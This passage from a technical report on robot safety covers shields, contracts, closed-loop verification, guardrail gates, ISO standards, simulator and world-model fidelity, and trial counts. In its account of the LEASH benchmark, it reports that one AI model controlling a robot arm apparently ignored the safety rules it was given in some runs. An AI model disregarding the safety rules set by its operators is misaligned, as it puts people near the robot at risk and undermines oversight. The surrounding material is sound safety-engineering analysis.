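Certification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes, and the small network chose among only three or four actions, such as turning left or driving forward. With SmolVLA, the shield changed only about 1% of the actions, but the robot's success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

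On a real indoor robot, a version of the system had no collisions in 18 attempts with the shield, while 28% of attempts without it ended in a collision. The robot reached its goal in 61% of attempts with or without the shield. The difference in collisions is unlikely to be luck, but 18 attempts are far too few to show that collisions are rare.

"Certified" also has a weaker meaning here than in an ordinary proof. The program samples inputs, and aims for 99.99% confidence that the small network breaks the rules in no more than 0.5% of the certified region. Corsi and colleagues derive a limit on how often violations can occur:

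share of steps with a violation ≤ ρ · d · μ

Here ρ is the permitted faulty share, 0.5%, and μ is the certified share of all inputs. The factor d is how many times more often the robot meets its most frequent inputs than it would if all inputs were equally common. If d is 100 for the indoor robot with the custom network, the limit is 0.005 × 100 × 0.789, or 39% of steps, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. The robot did far better in the tests. The value of d depends on where the large network takes the robot, so this guarantee also changes when the controller changes.

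The rules depend on the sensors and on the parts that carry out the action. The simulated indoor robot has 11 laser beams spread over the half-circle ahead. At a distance of 1 m, neighbouring beams are about 31 cm apart, so they could miss a chair leg. For the four-legged robot, Corsi and colleagues assume that a separate walking policy reliably carries out each movement, so the proof does not cover stumbles. They also exclude rules that depend on what an object is, such as not putting a glass near the edge of a table.

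### Contracts between perception and control

Engineers can also divide the proof for a modular robot at the handovers. They give each part a *contract* that states what it may assume about its inputs and must guarantee about its outputs. If every guarantee is at least as strong as the assumption that relies on it, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole robot.

The braking robot normally stops 0.4 m short of the box, so the errors from all its parts must total less than 0.4 m. Suppose the detector's contract limits the error in distance to 0.1 m and the delay to 0.1 s, in which the robot travels 0.2 m. Together these reduce the gap by at most 0.3 m, so the robot still stops at least 0.1 m short of the box. If a new detector meets the same contract, the proof of the braking doesn't have to be redone.

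Two errors that are harmless alone can pass separate tests but cause a collision together. Contracts prevent this because engineers divide the available slack between the parts in advance, so that all the permitted errors can occur at once without causing a collision.

The weak point is the proof that the detector meets its contract. "At most 0.1 m wrong for every box in every light" applies to every image the camera could record, and nobody has a formula for those images. Engineers can test the detector on many images and estimate how often it breaks the contract, but that frequency also depends on the rest of the robot. For example, a planner that follows closely behind lorries gives the detector more images in which something blocks the view. The compositional falsification search by Dreossi and colleagues can find situations in which a broken contract would matter, but it can't show how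 often the robot will be in them.

For an end-to-end policy, engineers can write a contract only for the output and have the conventional controller enforce the contract. For example, it could limit how far each action may move the hand.

### Proofs about the network in its loop

A more ambitious approach is to prove that the network and the robot are safe together. Verification programs for neural networks normally check a single decision. They search a given range of inputs for any that lead to a forbidden output, and if there are none, the network is safe for that range. Corsi and colleagues point out that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases quickly, and that current programs can handle only networks far smaller than foundation models, the large, broadly trained networks that VLAs are based on.

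Safe decisions at each step don't guarantee a safe run. If a rule forbids the braking robot to drive on once the box is within 0.5 m, a network can obey the rule and still hit the box, because by then the robot can no longer stop in time. A rule about the next step is enough for the simulated indoor robot in FEARL, because it moves at most about 6 cm per decision and has no momentum in the simulation.

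To verify the closed loop, a program starts with a set of possible states and calculates every action the network might output for them. It then uses a model of the robot to calculate every state that could follow, and repeats this for each step. The robot is safe for that number of steps if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. Because the sets have complicated shapes, programs replace them with simpler, slightly larger ones, and the excess can build up.

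A proof can fail even when the robot is safe. For example, the arm that carries a cup past a jar adds an error of up to 0.1 mm with each action and removes a tenth of its deviation, so it never strays more than 1 mm. If the program can establish only that the network removes between 0% and 20% of the deviation, it has to allow for the case in which nothing is removed. After 100 actions, it can't rule out a deviation of 1 cm, which would reach the jar, so the proof fails.

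For a policy that uses cameras, the program would also need a model of the image in every possible state, under all the lighting and clutter the robot might meet. Closed-loop proofs are therefore most practical for small networks that take in a few measured quantities, such as distances and speeds. Even then, the proof covers only the robot in the model, whose friction and delays may differ from the real robot's.

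### Gates that judge what an action means

Distances and forces don't describe every danger. A robot can carry a phone without hitting anything and then drop it in a bowl of water. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between safe motion, decisions that make sense in context, and behaviour that people find predictable, and argues that no single safeguard can handle all three. A filter on motor commands can't detect a dangerous way of handing over a knife, and a language model that could is too slow to prevent a collision. Safety training alone isn't enough either, because when the policy fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops its decision from reaching the motors.

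Kim and colleagues therefore propose guardrails outside the policy, which engineers can verify and update separately and which the policy cannot bypass. One would check plans and send bad ones back, and another would filter the motor commands. But verifying a guardrail separately shows only that it meets its specification, not what coverage it has with a particular policy, so the objection by Terrosi and colleagues still applies.

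Sinha and colleagues point out that a guardrail for a robot that does many different tasks may need to cover safety just as broadly. Such a guardrail would probably contain a large network of its own, which is as hard to verify as the policy. Handing over to a person whenever the robot is uncertain can overwhelm the operators with requests.

In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails of this kind on robot arms controlled directly by general-purpose AI models. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some instructions are dangerous from the start. In other tasks, the danger lies in the route, appears during the movement, comes from a misleading note in the scene, or depends on something the user said earlier. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the arm is about to put a dumbbell in it. People judged each run and counted it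 as harmful even if it only risked harm, as when the arm carried a knife above someone's hand.

LEASH adds three gates. The first checks the instruction against the camera images before the robot starts, and the second checks each proposed action. The third pauses long movements just before the gripper opens or something pours. At each gate, a fast decision model gives a safety score, and the robot may continue only if the score is above a threshold. The model that controls the arm also receives the safety rules that the gates apply. The table shows how many of 276 simulated runs were harmful, calculated from the published rates.

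| Model controlling the arm | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51 | 4 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 169 | 35 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25 | 16 | 36% |

The same safeguards removed all the harm with one model and about a third of it with another. Gemini 4 Argon caused the least harm without the safeguards, but more than GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol with them. An engineer who chose the model that did best without safeguards would therefore have ended up with a more dangerous robot, much as in the driving simulation. The reductions reflect more than the gates' coverage, because the written rules also changed how the models behaved. Zhu and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon seemed to ignore those rules in some runs.

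On the real arm, four models caused harm in two to five of 13 runs without LEASH and in none with it. That is encouraging, but an arm that caused harm in one run out of ten would still have a 25% chance of completing 13 runs without any. A fifth model, Grok 4.7, caused harm in ten runs without LEASH and five with it. Part of its harm came from unsteady motion, including blows to the table and the wrist camera, which a gate can't prevent by approving only sensible plans.

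Some of the safety came from the robots doing less. None of the four models safely completed either of two tasks near a person's hand, moving a cleaver around it and handing over a small knife. The gates added only about 2% to the length of the average simulated run, but that run took about four minutes. Robots this slow leave time to review each action, but a car or a walking robot often would not.

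### When stopping is the dangerous action

All these safeguards need a safe response to fall back on. For an arm bolted to the floor, that response is usually to stop, since mechanical brakes can hold its joints in place with the power off. But a robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright. Mint quotes the safety engineer Michele Silva's warning that a humanoid can fall over and crush someone if it loses power.

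Some of these robots weigh nearly 200 pounds, or about 90 kg. If a robot 1.7 m tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. A monitor that cut the power to prevent a light touch from the robot's hand could make the robot fall and cause a much worse accident.

A better response is to step back, crouch or sit down, but this requires a controller that can balance. On many robots that controller is a learned policy, as on the bicycle robot described earlier. The monitor then has to rely on the same policy it is supposed to check, and a single fault in that policy can both create the hazard and make the response fail. If the engineers build a separate controller for emergencies, they have to show that it can take over from any posture the main controller might leave the robot in.

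The outcome of a stop also depends on its timing. A robot with both feet on the ground may be able to crouch within a second, while one in mid-stride may have to finish the step first. The point of no return therefore changes throughout each step, and the monitor has to act before it.

Manufacturers are trying to make falls less dangerous. Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its 176-pound humanoid 4NE1 to try to regain its balance after a fault, such as a knee joint that stops responding, and to collapse onto itself if it can't. Nvidia's Amit Goel told Mint that a humanoid's safety system and its main system need to exchange information often. These exchanges may improve the robot's responses, but each one is another way for an error in the main system to affect the safety system.

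### What the standards require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) thoroughly revised in 2025. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers hazards that come from the robot's use, such as welding or cutting, and sets requirements for robot applications and the cells in which they run, including how machines and components fit together.

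Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 version, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Each has a *performance level*, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels in Part 2. An emergency stop needs level c. A protective stop, which a device such as a light curtain triggers, needs the stricter level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s also needs level d. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

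A performance level describes a component, while coverage also depends on the robot and the situations the robot gets into. A stop function may work every time something triggers it, yet fail to prevent an injury because the sensor detected the person too late.

The standard therefore also has requirements for the complete application. For robots that work beside people without a fence, Part 2 limits the force and pressure of any contact, with different limits for clamping a part of the body and for only pushing it aside. The company IDEC explains that a robot alone can't be approved as "collaborative", because approval applies to the application, including the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment. For example, an otherwise safe arm may be dangerous when it holds a knife. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements Part 2* (2025) links the clauses to EU legal requirements on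 power failure, loss of stability and the assembly of machinery.

According to the software-safety company Validas, Annex G of ISO 10218 recommends ways to check each protective measure, such as practical tests or a design review. ISO 10218 doesn't cover software itself and refers instead to ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. Those two standards suit software that engineers can check against a written specification, which a learned policy doesn't have. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the learned policy out of the safety functions and rely on conventional ones, in line with the product argument. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers that meet ISO 10218 have been presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive.

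Existing standards don't fully cover industrial balancing robots. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by ISO, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in industry. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have.

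The draft covers all significant hazards of these robots in normal use and in misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover humanoids in homes. A committee is still reviewing the text. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, with publication planned for around May 2028. Like Part 1 of ISO 10218, it concerns the robot alone. ISO plans a separate second part on integrating these robots into their applications, which affects how dangerous a fall is. For example, a fall that could be harmless in an empty aisle could kill someone at a workbench.

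## What a simulator must get right

Engineers run most tests of a complete robot in a simulator, so they need to know what a simulated result implies for the real machine. Suppose an arm attempts a task from ten starting positions, once in reality and once in the simulator. The real arm fails from positions 3 and 7, and the simulated arm fails from positions 1 and 9. Both succeed in 80% of attempts, but the simulator reproduced neither real failure. An engineer who repairs the two simulated failures may leave both real ones unfixed.

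Agreement between a simulator and reality can mean any of four things:

| Agreement | What has to match | What an engineer can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | The order of several policies from best to worst | Choosing a policy to develop further |
| Same success rate | The share of runs in which each policy succeeds | Predicting how often the robot will fail in similar conditions |
| Same failing starts | The outcome from each starting position | Finding the conditions in which the robot fails |
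| Same failure | The moment and the cause of each failure | Finding the least safe moment and trying out a repair |

A simulator that reproduces every failure at the right moment and for the right reason also gets the failing starts, the success rates and the ranking right, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real attempts and in 60%, 70% and 80% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks them correctly, and its success rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, because Pearson's coefficient r equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, even if the two sets of rates are far apart. But the worst policy fails in 80% of real attempts and only 40% of simulated ones.

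A real run and a simulated run can also fail in different ways from the same starting position. Suppose both arms start from position 3. The real arm grips a full cup off-centre and tips it over in second 6, while the simulated arm hits the shelf in second 2. Slowing the arm near the shelf would prevent only the simulated failure.

The share of matching outcomes is a poor measure of agreement on failing starts, because even unrelated results mostly match when failures are rare. Two unrelated sets of results would match 68% of the time if each had a 20% failure rate, and 98% of the time if each had a 1% failure rate. More useful measures are the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and the share of simulated failures that also occur on the real robot. In the ten attempts above, six outcomes match, but both of these shares are zero.

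A real robot doesn't always get the same result from the same start. If an arm has a 55% chance of success at each attempt, as π0.5 seemed to have when packing snacks, two real attempts would have the same outcome only about half the time, and even a perfect simulator would match a real attempt no more often. The engineer therefore has to run each start several times, both in simulation and on the real robot, and compare the probabilities of failure.

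### The same tests in two driving simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested whether two commercial simulators gave the same results for PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They used PreScan, in which Ul Haq and colleagues tested their steering networks, and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as possible, with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed.

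In each simulator, the program made 40 runs of 150 minutes and produced 400 scenarios. All 800 ended in a collision or a near miss. A scenario counted as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

| Where the search ran | Violations found | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 of 400 | 78 (34%) |
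| Pro-SiVIC | 236 of 400 | 212 (90%) |

The two totals are almost equal, but they come from separate searches, each for weaknesses that appeared in its own simulator. PreScan's 400 scenarios had a violation rate of 57% in PreScan but only 29% in Pro-SiVIC.

The violations disappeared for two reasons. In 106 of PreScan's scenarios, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close in Pro-SiVIC, so the simulators must have moved them differently. In another 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. Conversely, in 38 scenarios, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed her in Pro-SiVIC.

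An engineer looking for the cause of the violations would have reached different conclusions in the two simulators. Borg and colleagues found that PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario where the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more, and this was the only pattern that held in both simulators. They had no real car for comparison, so they couldn't tell which simulator was closer to reality.

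### A small car and its digital copy

Stocco and colleagues used a real vehicle, the small car whose steering angles matched those of its simulated copy but whose path did not. The car was one-sixteenth of full size and drove at up to 5 km/h on an 11-metre indoor track. They trained three network designs separately for the real and simulated worlds, and all six networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

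They then made driving harder by altering the camera images as the car drove, using 19 kinds of change, such as blur, fog and different brightness, each at five strengths. With three network designs, this gave 285 pairs of laps, one real and one simulated. They recorded whether the car stayed on the track, left it briefly or left it for good, and in which of five sectors this happened.

The counts from Stocco and colleagues allow a comparison at three of the four levels. The simulated car completed 88 laps (31%) without leaving the track and the real car completed 79 (28%), so the success rates were close. Agreement on individual laps was lower. In a separate count, 25 of the 86 settings listed as safe in simulation led to a failure on the real track. The two counts together imply that simulated and real outcomes matched about 85% of the time, compared with 58% if they were unrelated but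 had the same success rates. About one in eight real failures did not appear in simulation.

Agreement on how and where the cars failed was lower still. Both cars failed in about 181 settings, but their severity scores, which combine the type of failure with the sector, matched in only about 104 of them. A matching score doesn't show that the cars failed for the same reason.

The overall success rates in simulation and reality were similar partly because errors cancelled out. With altered brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the networks completed 18 of 45 simulated laps but only 7 real ones. With reduced image resolution, they completed 30 simulated laps and 35 real ones. An engineer who relied on the simulator would have been far too optimistic about how the car would perform in changing light.

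Stocco and colleagues used different networks in the simulator and the real world, so their comparison doesn't isolate the difference between simulator and reality. They also ran each setting only once in each world, so chance may explain some of the mismatches.

They found they could choose which simulated laps to repeat on the real car by measuring how uncertain the network was during each one. They estimated this uncertainty by repeatedly switching off random parts of the network. Repeating only the laps with above-median uncertainty would have avoided 44 of the 86 real tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures. In all four missed failures, the car left the track for good.

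### Asking several simulators

If one simulator can't be trusted, an engineer can require several to give the same result. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe MultiSim, a program that checks for agreement as it searches for failures. It runs each test road in two simulators, looks for roads on which the car leaves its lane in both, and gives less priority to roads where the results differ. They call a failure "valid" if it occurs in all three simulators in the study, BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity.

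The MultiSim experiments tested three lane-keeping systems and took about 1,395 hours of computing. On average, 70% of the failures that MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. Running two separate searches and exchanging their results afterwards gave 65%.

The benefit depended on which simulators were paired. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2, a simple steering network, but only 25% were valid for TCP, a more complex system. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figures were 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. An engineer with a new system wouldn't know in advance which pair to use.

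A "valid" failure also may not be real, because the tests used no physical car. Suppose each of two simulators wrongly shows a failure in 10% of safe runs. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in 1% of safe runs. If both leave out the same steering delay, they could be wrong together in as many as 10%. Requiring agreement also has a drawback for safety, because the search gives lower priority to a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

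### Robot arms in generated video

Testing real robot arms is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 hours of human work for 2,500 real attempts with the vision-language-action model OpenVLA. A conventional physics simulator calculates motion from equations, but somebody has to build every object and scene. Some newer tools reconstruct a scene from recordings of the real one, which still requires access to that place. Kim's ROBOGATE uses a conventional simulator and has not yet been compared with a real arm.

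Many researchers now use a *world model* instead, a network trained on recordings of robots to predict the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action. The policy chooses its next action based on the predicted image, and the world model then predicts what the cameras would see after that action. This closes the loop without a physical robot or a hand-built scene.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, report the highest correlation. They ran eight policies inside their world model, starting from the opening images of RoboArena, a real-world benchmark, and produced 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o, a general AI model, scored each run from 0 to 5 using sampled images. The work took 100 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor.

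The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on the real benchmark. With a plain success rate instead of the six-level score, the correlation was 0.901. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did the scoring, the two correlations were 0.944 and 0.876. All four were calculated across only eight policies, and the 95% confidence interval for 0.901 runs from about 0.54 to 0.98 by the usual approximation.

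The scoring method helps explain why the ranking is so good and why it reveals little about safety. World models often make mistakes when the gripper touches something. An object may disappear, for example. Jeon and colleagues didn't want to blame the policy for this, so if the world model breaks down at first contact, they give the run 3 points out of 5 for reaching the object. This is fair to the policies, but it makes the score depend less on what happens during contact, when an arm can crush an object or press on a hand.

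The judge also scores each half of a run separately, using one image a second, and keeps the higher score. If the policy completes its task in the first half, the judge skips the second. An arm that puts a cup on a plate in the first half and knocks it onto the floor in the second could therefore still get full marks.

Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to place the robot in scenes such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with their results on the ordinary benchmark. This shows mainly that the order of the policies hardly changed with the scenery. Because no real robot worked in those places, the result can't show how any of the policies would fail in a real mine.

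### Matched starts and paired runs

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, came closer to comparing individual failures by running policies from the same starting positions in the real world and the simulator. For each real task, they recorded about 600 short sessions of a two-armed robot handling the objects, which took one person about six hours. They trained a separate world model for each task, in about 18 hours on one data-centre processor. The model generates 15 images a second on one consumer graphics card.

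Wang and colleagues tested ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0 and π0.5, including versions from earlier in training. The tasks were pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. They tested each version from 20 starting positions per task. They describe the correlation between simulated and real scores as strong, with simulated scores slightly higher on every task except pushing the block.

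The comparison used scores averaged over the 20 starting positions. Each simulated run had a real counterpart, so the same experiment could have shown whether the failures matched. The starting positions also came from the range in the world model's training data, so the results don't cover unfamiliar situations, where the policies are more likely to fail and the world model is more likely to be wrong.

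Their scores also measure progress rather than safety. For the T-shaped block, the score is the largest overlap with the target at any time in the run. A safety test would have to look for the worst moment.

Ma and colleagues do score individual runs. Their benchmark, WMBench, has 2,989 recordings of real arms doing eight kinds of task, about half of them with a policy in control. A policy starts from the first image of a real test recording and continues in the world model. Three people then compare the generated run with the real one:

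- 3 points: the same outcome, with the arm and objects moving as in the real run
- 2 points: the same outcome, but with distorted objects or unrealistic physics
- 1 point: the wrong outcome in a stable video
- 0 points: the wrong outcome in a video that falls apart

A score of 2 or 3 means that the simulated and real runs from that starting position either both succeeded or both failed. A score of 3 nearly requires the same failure, although people judge the collisions by eye and don't have to identify a cause. Ma and colleagues collected scores for runs from more than 100 teams in a public competition. The runs contained 324,000 short segments in total, mostly 20 to 30 per run. They report that their own world model, GigaWorld-1, trained on more than 12,000 hours of video, did 14.9% better than strong competitors on their main measure of agreement.

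They also trained an AI model to do the scoring. On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 88% of the time and was within one point 99% of the time. A one-point error can still matter, because a score of 1 means the outcome was wrong and a score of 2 means it was right.

People generally gave higher scores to world models whose video looked better. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with the human scores, the highest of any group of measures. But measures of how steady the background (−0.45) and surface textures (−0.42) stayed had negative correlations. A world model can do well on these by producing a still image whatever the robot does. An AI model's rating of contact, friction and force transfer had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11).

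A simulator that ignores the robot's actions has a serious fault for safety testing. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. A world model scored 0.158 when it received no actions and 0.162 when it received them through a common method called cross-attention. Encoding the actions as images aligned with the camera view raised the score to 0.353. A world model that mostly ignores the actions and has learned from mostly successful recordings may show a success even when the policy makes a dangerous mistake.

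The path score has its own weakness for studying when a failure happens. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses parts of one path to fit the other, so an arm that reaches the right place half a second late can still score well.

### Why video can't show force

None of these scoring schemes for world models measures contact force or harm. The omission matters because two motions that look the same can have very different forces. When a robot's hand hits a springy surface, the peak force is roughly

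F = v √(km)

where v is the speed of the hand, m is its effective mass and k is the stiffness of the surface. Suppose a hand with an effective mass of 4 kg moves at 0.25 m/s. On a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the peak force is 50 N and the hand sinks in by 5 mm. On a surface four times as stiff, the force is 100 N and the hand sinks in by 2.5 mm.

The force has doubled, but the hand's position differs by only 2.5 mm. Wang and colleagues mostly use images of 128 by 128 pixels. If such an image shows a 60 cm width of table, each pixel covers almost 5 mm, so the positions differ by about half a pixel. A world model could therefore predict the video almost perfectly and still not show which contact would injure someone.

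RoboWorld calculates the arm's joint positions by adding up the movements that the policy commands. When a real robot's hand hits a table, the hand stops and the motors push harder, but in RoboWorld the calculated joints keep moving as if nothing were in the way. The policy then receives those positions as its next input. A physics simulator calculates forces, but it needs accurate values for stiffness, mass and friction to get them right.

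### Small errors near the limit

A simulator's error changes the test result only if it is larger than the robot's safety margin. The braking robot, for example, starts to brake 2 m from the box and stops 0.4 m short. If the real floor allows it to slow at only 1.4 m/s² instead of the simulated 2 m/s², it needs 2.03 m and hits the box. If it had started to brake 4 m away, it would have stopped in time despite the same error in friction.

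A simulator's average accuracy hides the errors that matter most. Suppose its clearances are wrong by up to half a metre. In 100 test runs, 95 might end with more than a metre to spare or in an obvious crash, and the simulator would get all of those right. If the other five end within a few centimetres of the box, the simulator could be wrong about whether the robot hits it in all five and still be right in 95% of runs.

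Delay has a similar effect. Stocco and colleagues point out that their real car took time to respond to the network's steering, while the simulated one didn't. For the braking robot, a simulator that leaves out a delay of 0.25 s would show a safe stop where the real robot crashes. A world model can also hide the time a policy takes to compute. In RoboWorld's loop, the next image appears only after the policy has chosen its actions, so nothing moves while the policy computes, whereas a real person would keep moving.

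Sensor errors matter most when they persist and when the robot has little time left to correct them. A simulator therefore has to reproduce how often faults such as glare happen, when they happen, and how long they last.

People are the hardest part to simulate. The pedestrian in the tests by Borg and colleagues crosses the road without reacting to the car. A real person might stop, run or step back, and any of these could prevent the collision or cause it. Someone working beside a robot arm might pull a hand away or reach in to catch a falling object. Where people can react, the simulator needs a model of how they respond to the robot being tested, and their responses may change after a policy update.

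### Why a search finds the simulator's mistakes

A search for failures makes simulator errors more harmful, because it selects for them. The simulated margin is the real margin plus an error:

m_sim = m_real + e

A program that looks for the smallest simulated margin, m_sim, will find runs in which the real margin is small, but also runs in which the simulator's error, e, is large and negative. Suppose 1,000 runs would all really end with a clearance of 0.5 m, and the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. About six of the runs will look like collisions. A random run has a 0.6% chance of being one of them, but a search for the worst run will almost always return one. The lowest simulated clearance will be about −0.15 m. With 100,000 runs it will be about −0.4 m, so a more thorough search makes the false collision look more severe.

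If a real collision has a large positive e, it looks safe in the simulator, so the search moves away from it. Searching longer in that simulator will not find it.

The driving studies show signs of this effect. Two thirds of the violations that the search found in PreScan disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. When Sorokin and colleagues searched in a single simulator, over half of the failures they found didn't occur in all three of their simulators. Both studies compared simulators only with each other, so the share of failures that wouldn't occur on a real road could be higher or lower.

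Stocco and colleagues tested a simulated and a real car by adding patterns to every camera image that were calculated to push the steering to one side. The patterns made the car leave the track in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 of 36 real ones. The driving model Chauffeur failed 8 of its 12 simulated laps and none of its real ones. The real car did no worse than the simulated one in any of the 36 settings. They suggest that the simulator's clean images are easier to manipulate than noisy real ones. A search over camera images in such a simulator would therefore tend to find attacks that don't work on the real car.

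An engineer can filter out many false failures before using a real robot. She can repeat each failing run with slightly different friction, contact stiffness and delay, and set the failure aside if it occurs only at one exact combination of values. She can also repeat the run in a second simulator. Failures that still occur after these changes are good candidates for a staged test on the real robot, using a padded dummy in place of a person.

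This procedure can't find failures that don't occur in the simulator. To look for those, the tester has to start from the real robot's failures. For each one, she recreates the starting conditions in the simulator, runs the same policy several times, and compares the time the failure began, the first contact and the peak force with the real recording. If the simulated robot succeeds every time, the simulator is missing something that contributed to the real failure, and its safe results in similar conditions are also in doubt.

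## How many tests the whole robot needs

A simulator can miss a real failure, so some of the evidence for a robot's safety has to come from trials of the robot itself. These trials are slow, and a safe robot completes nearly all of them without failing. The number of trials without a failure limits what an engineer can conclude from them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 13.9%, twenty trials would all go well only 5% of the time. An engineer who has seen twenty clean trials can therefore rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence. The general formula for this upper limit is:

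p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 13.9% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours |

Corsi and colleagues ran a shielded indoor robot 18 times without a collision, but it could still collide in up to 15.3% of attempts. The robot may be much safer than that limit, but the trials can't establish this.

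Robotics studies rarely run as many trials as the lower rows of this table list. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands. Among the 39 papers that stated the number of real trials per condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. Another 19 papers reported experiments on a real robot but did not give the number of trials.

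The 500 hours also leave out resets and repairs. Abuelsamen cites AutoEval, an automated test station that completed about 850 attempts in 24 hours, with three human interventions and regular pauses to cool the motors. At that pace, 30,000 trials would take five weeks.

A single failure increases the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact upper limit on the failure rate, which can be calculated for any number of failures k. For 95% confidence, this limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. With one failure in 30,000 trials, the limit is 1.6 in 10,000. Bringing it back down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,400 trials in total, with no further failures.

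She can't simply add the extra 17,400 trials after seeing the failure, though. If she accepts the robot after either 30,000 trials with no failures or 47,400 trials with one, a robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

The test is also hard to pass for robots that are safer than the limit requires. A robot that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail less than once in about 285,000 trials on average.

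### Trials that repeat one another

Independent trials are fairly easy to arrange in a simulator. GS and colleagues reset everything before each run and draw a new starting position and new noise. On a real robot, a hundred trials in one afternoon share the same light, camera calibration and worn gripper pads. If the robot fails only in low evening sun, all hundred trials may succeed, and another hundred the next afternoon would add almost no new information.

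Objects cause the same difficulty. Suppose an arm handles 20 objects 50 times each without a failure. If the 1,000 trials were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.3%. But if an object's shape determines whether the arm drops it, the engineer has tested only 20 cases, and up to 13.9% of similar objects could still cause a failure. Abuelsamen therefore recommends counting objects instead of trials when the claim is about unfamiliar objects. Of the 40 papers in the survey that stated how many such objects they used, half used ten or fewer.

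The trials must also match the robot's future work. If an engineer runs 30,000 trials in a tidy laboratory, the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies only to work in similar laboratories.

### Miles on the road

For cars, the same calculation gives a distance. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017) cites estimates that Americans drive about 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes and about 100 million miles between fatal ones. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does at least as well, its maker would have to drive it 1.6 million miles without a reported crash and 300 million without a fatal one. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, made this argument well known. Its figure was 275 million miles, based on a slightly higher death rate.

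A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day covers 1.6 million miles in eight days and 300 million in about four years, so large fleets can quickly produce evidence about common crashes. But a low rate of common crashes doesn't guarantee a low rate of fatal ones, because the share of crashes that kill someone may differ between an automated car and a human driver. Driving the 300 million miles is also dangerous, because cars that only just met the human standard would average three fatal crashes over that distance.

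### After the policy changes

In those four years, the maker would probably update the driving software many times. Gao and colleagues state that newly trained parameters need validation before release. Since retraining can change a network's actions in any situation, the strict rule is to restart the count at zero after every update.

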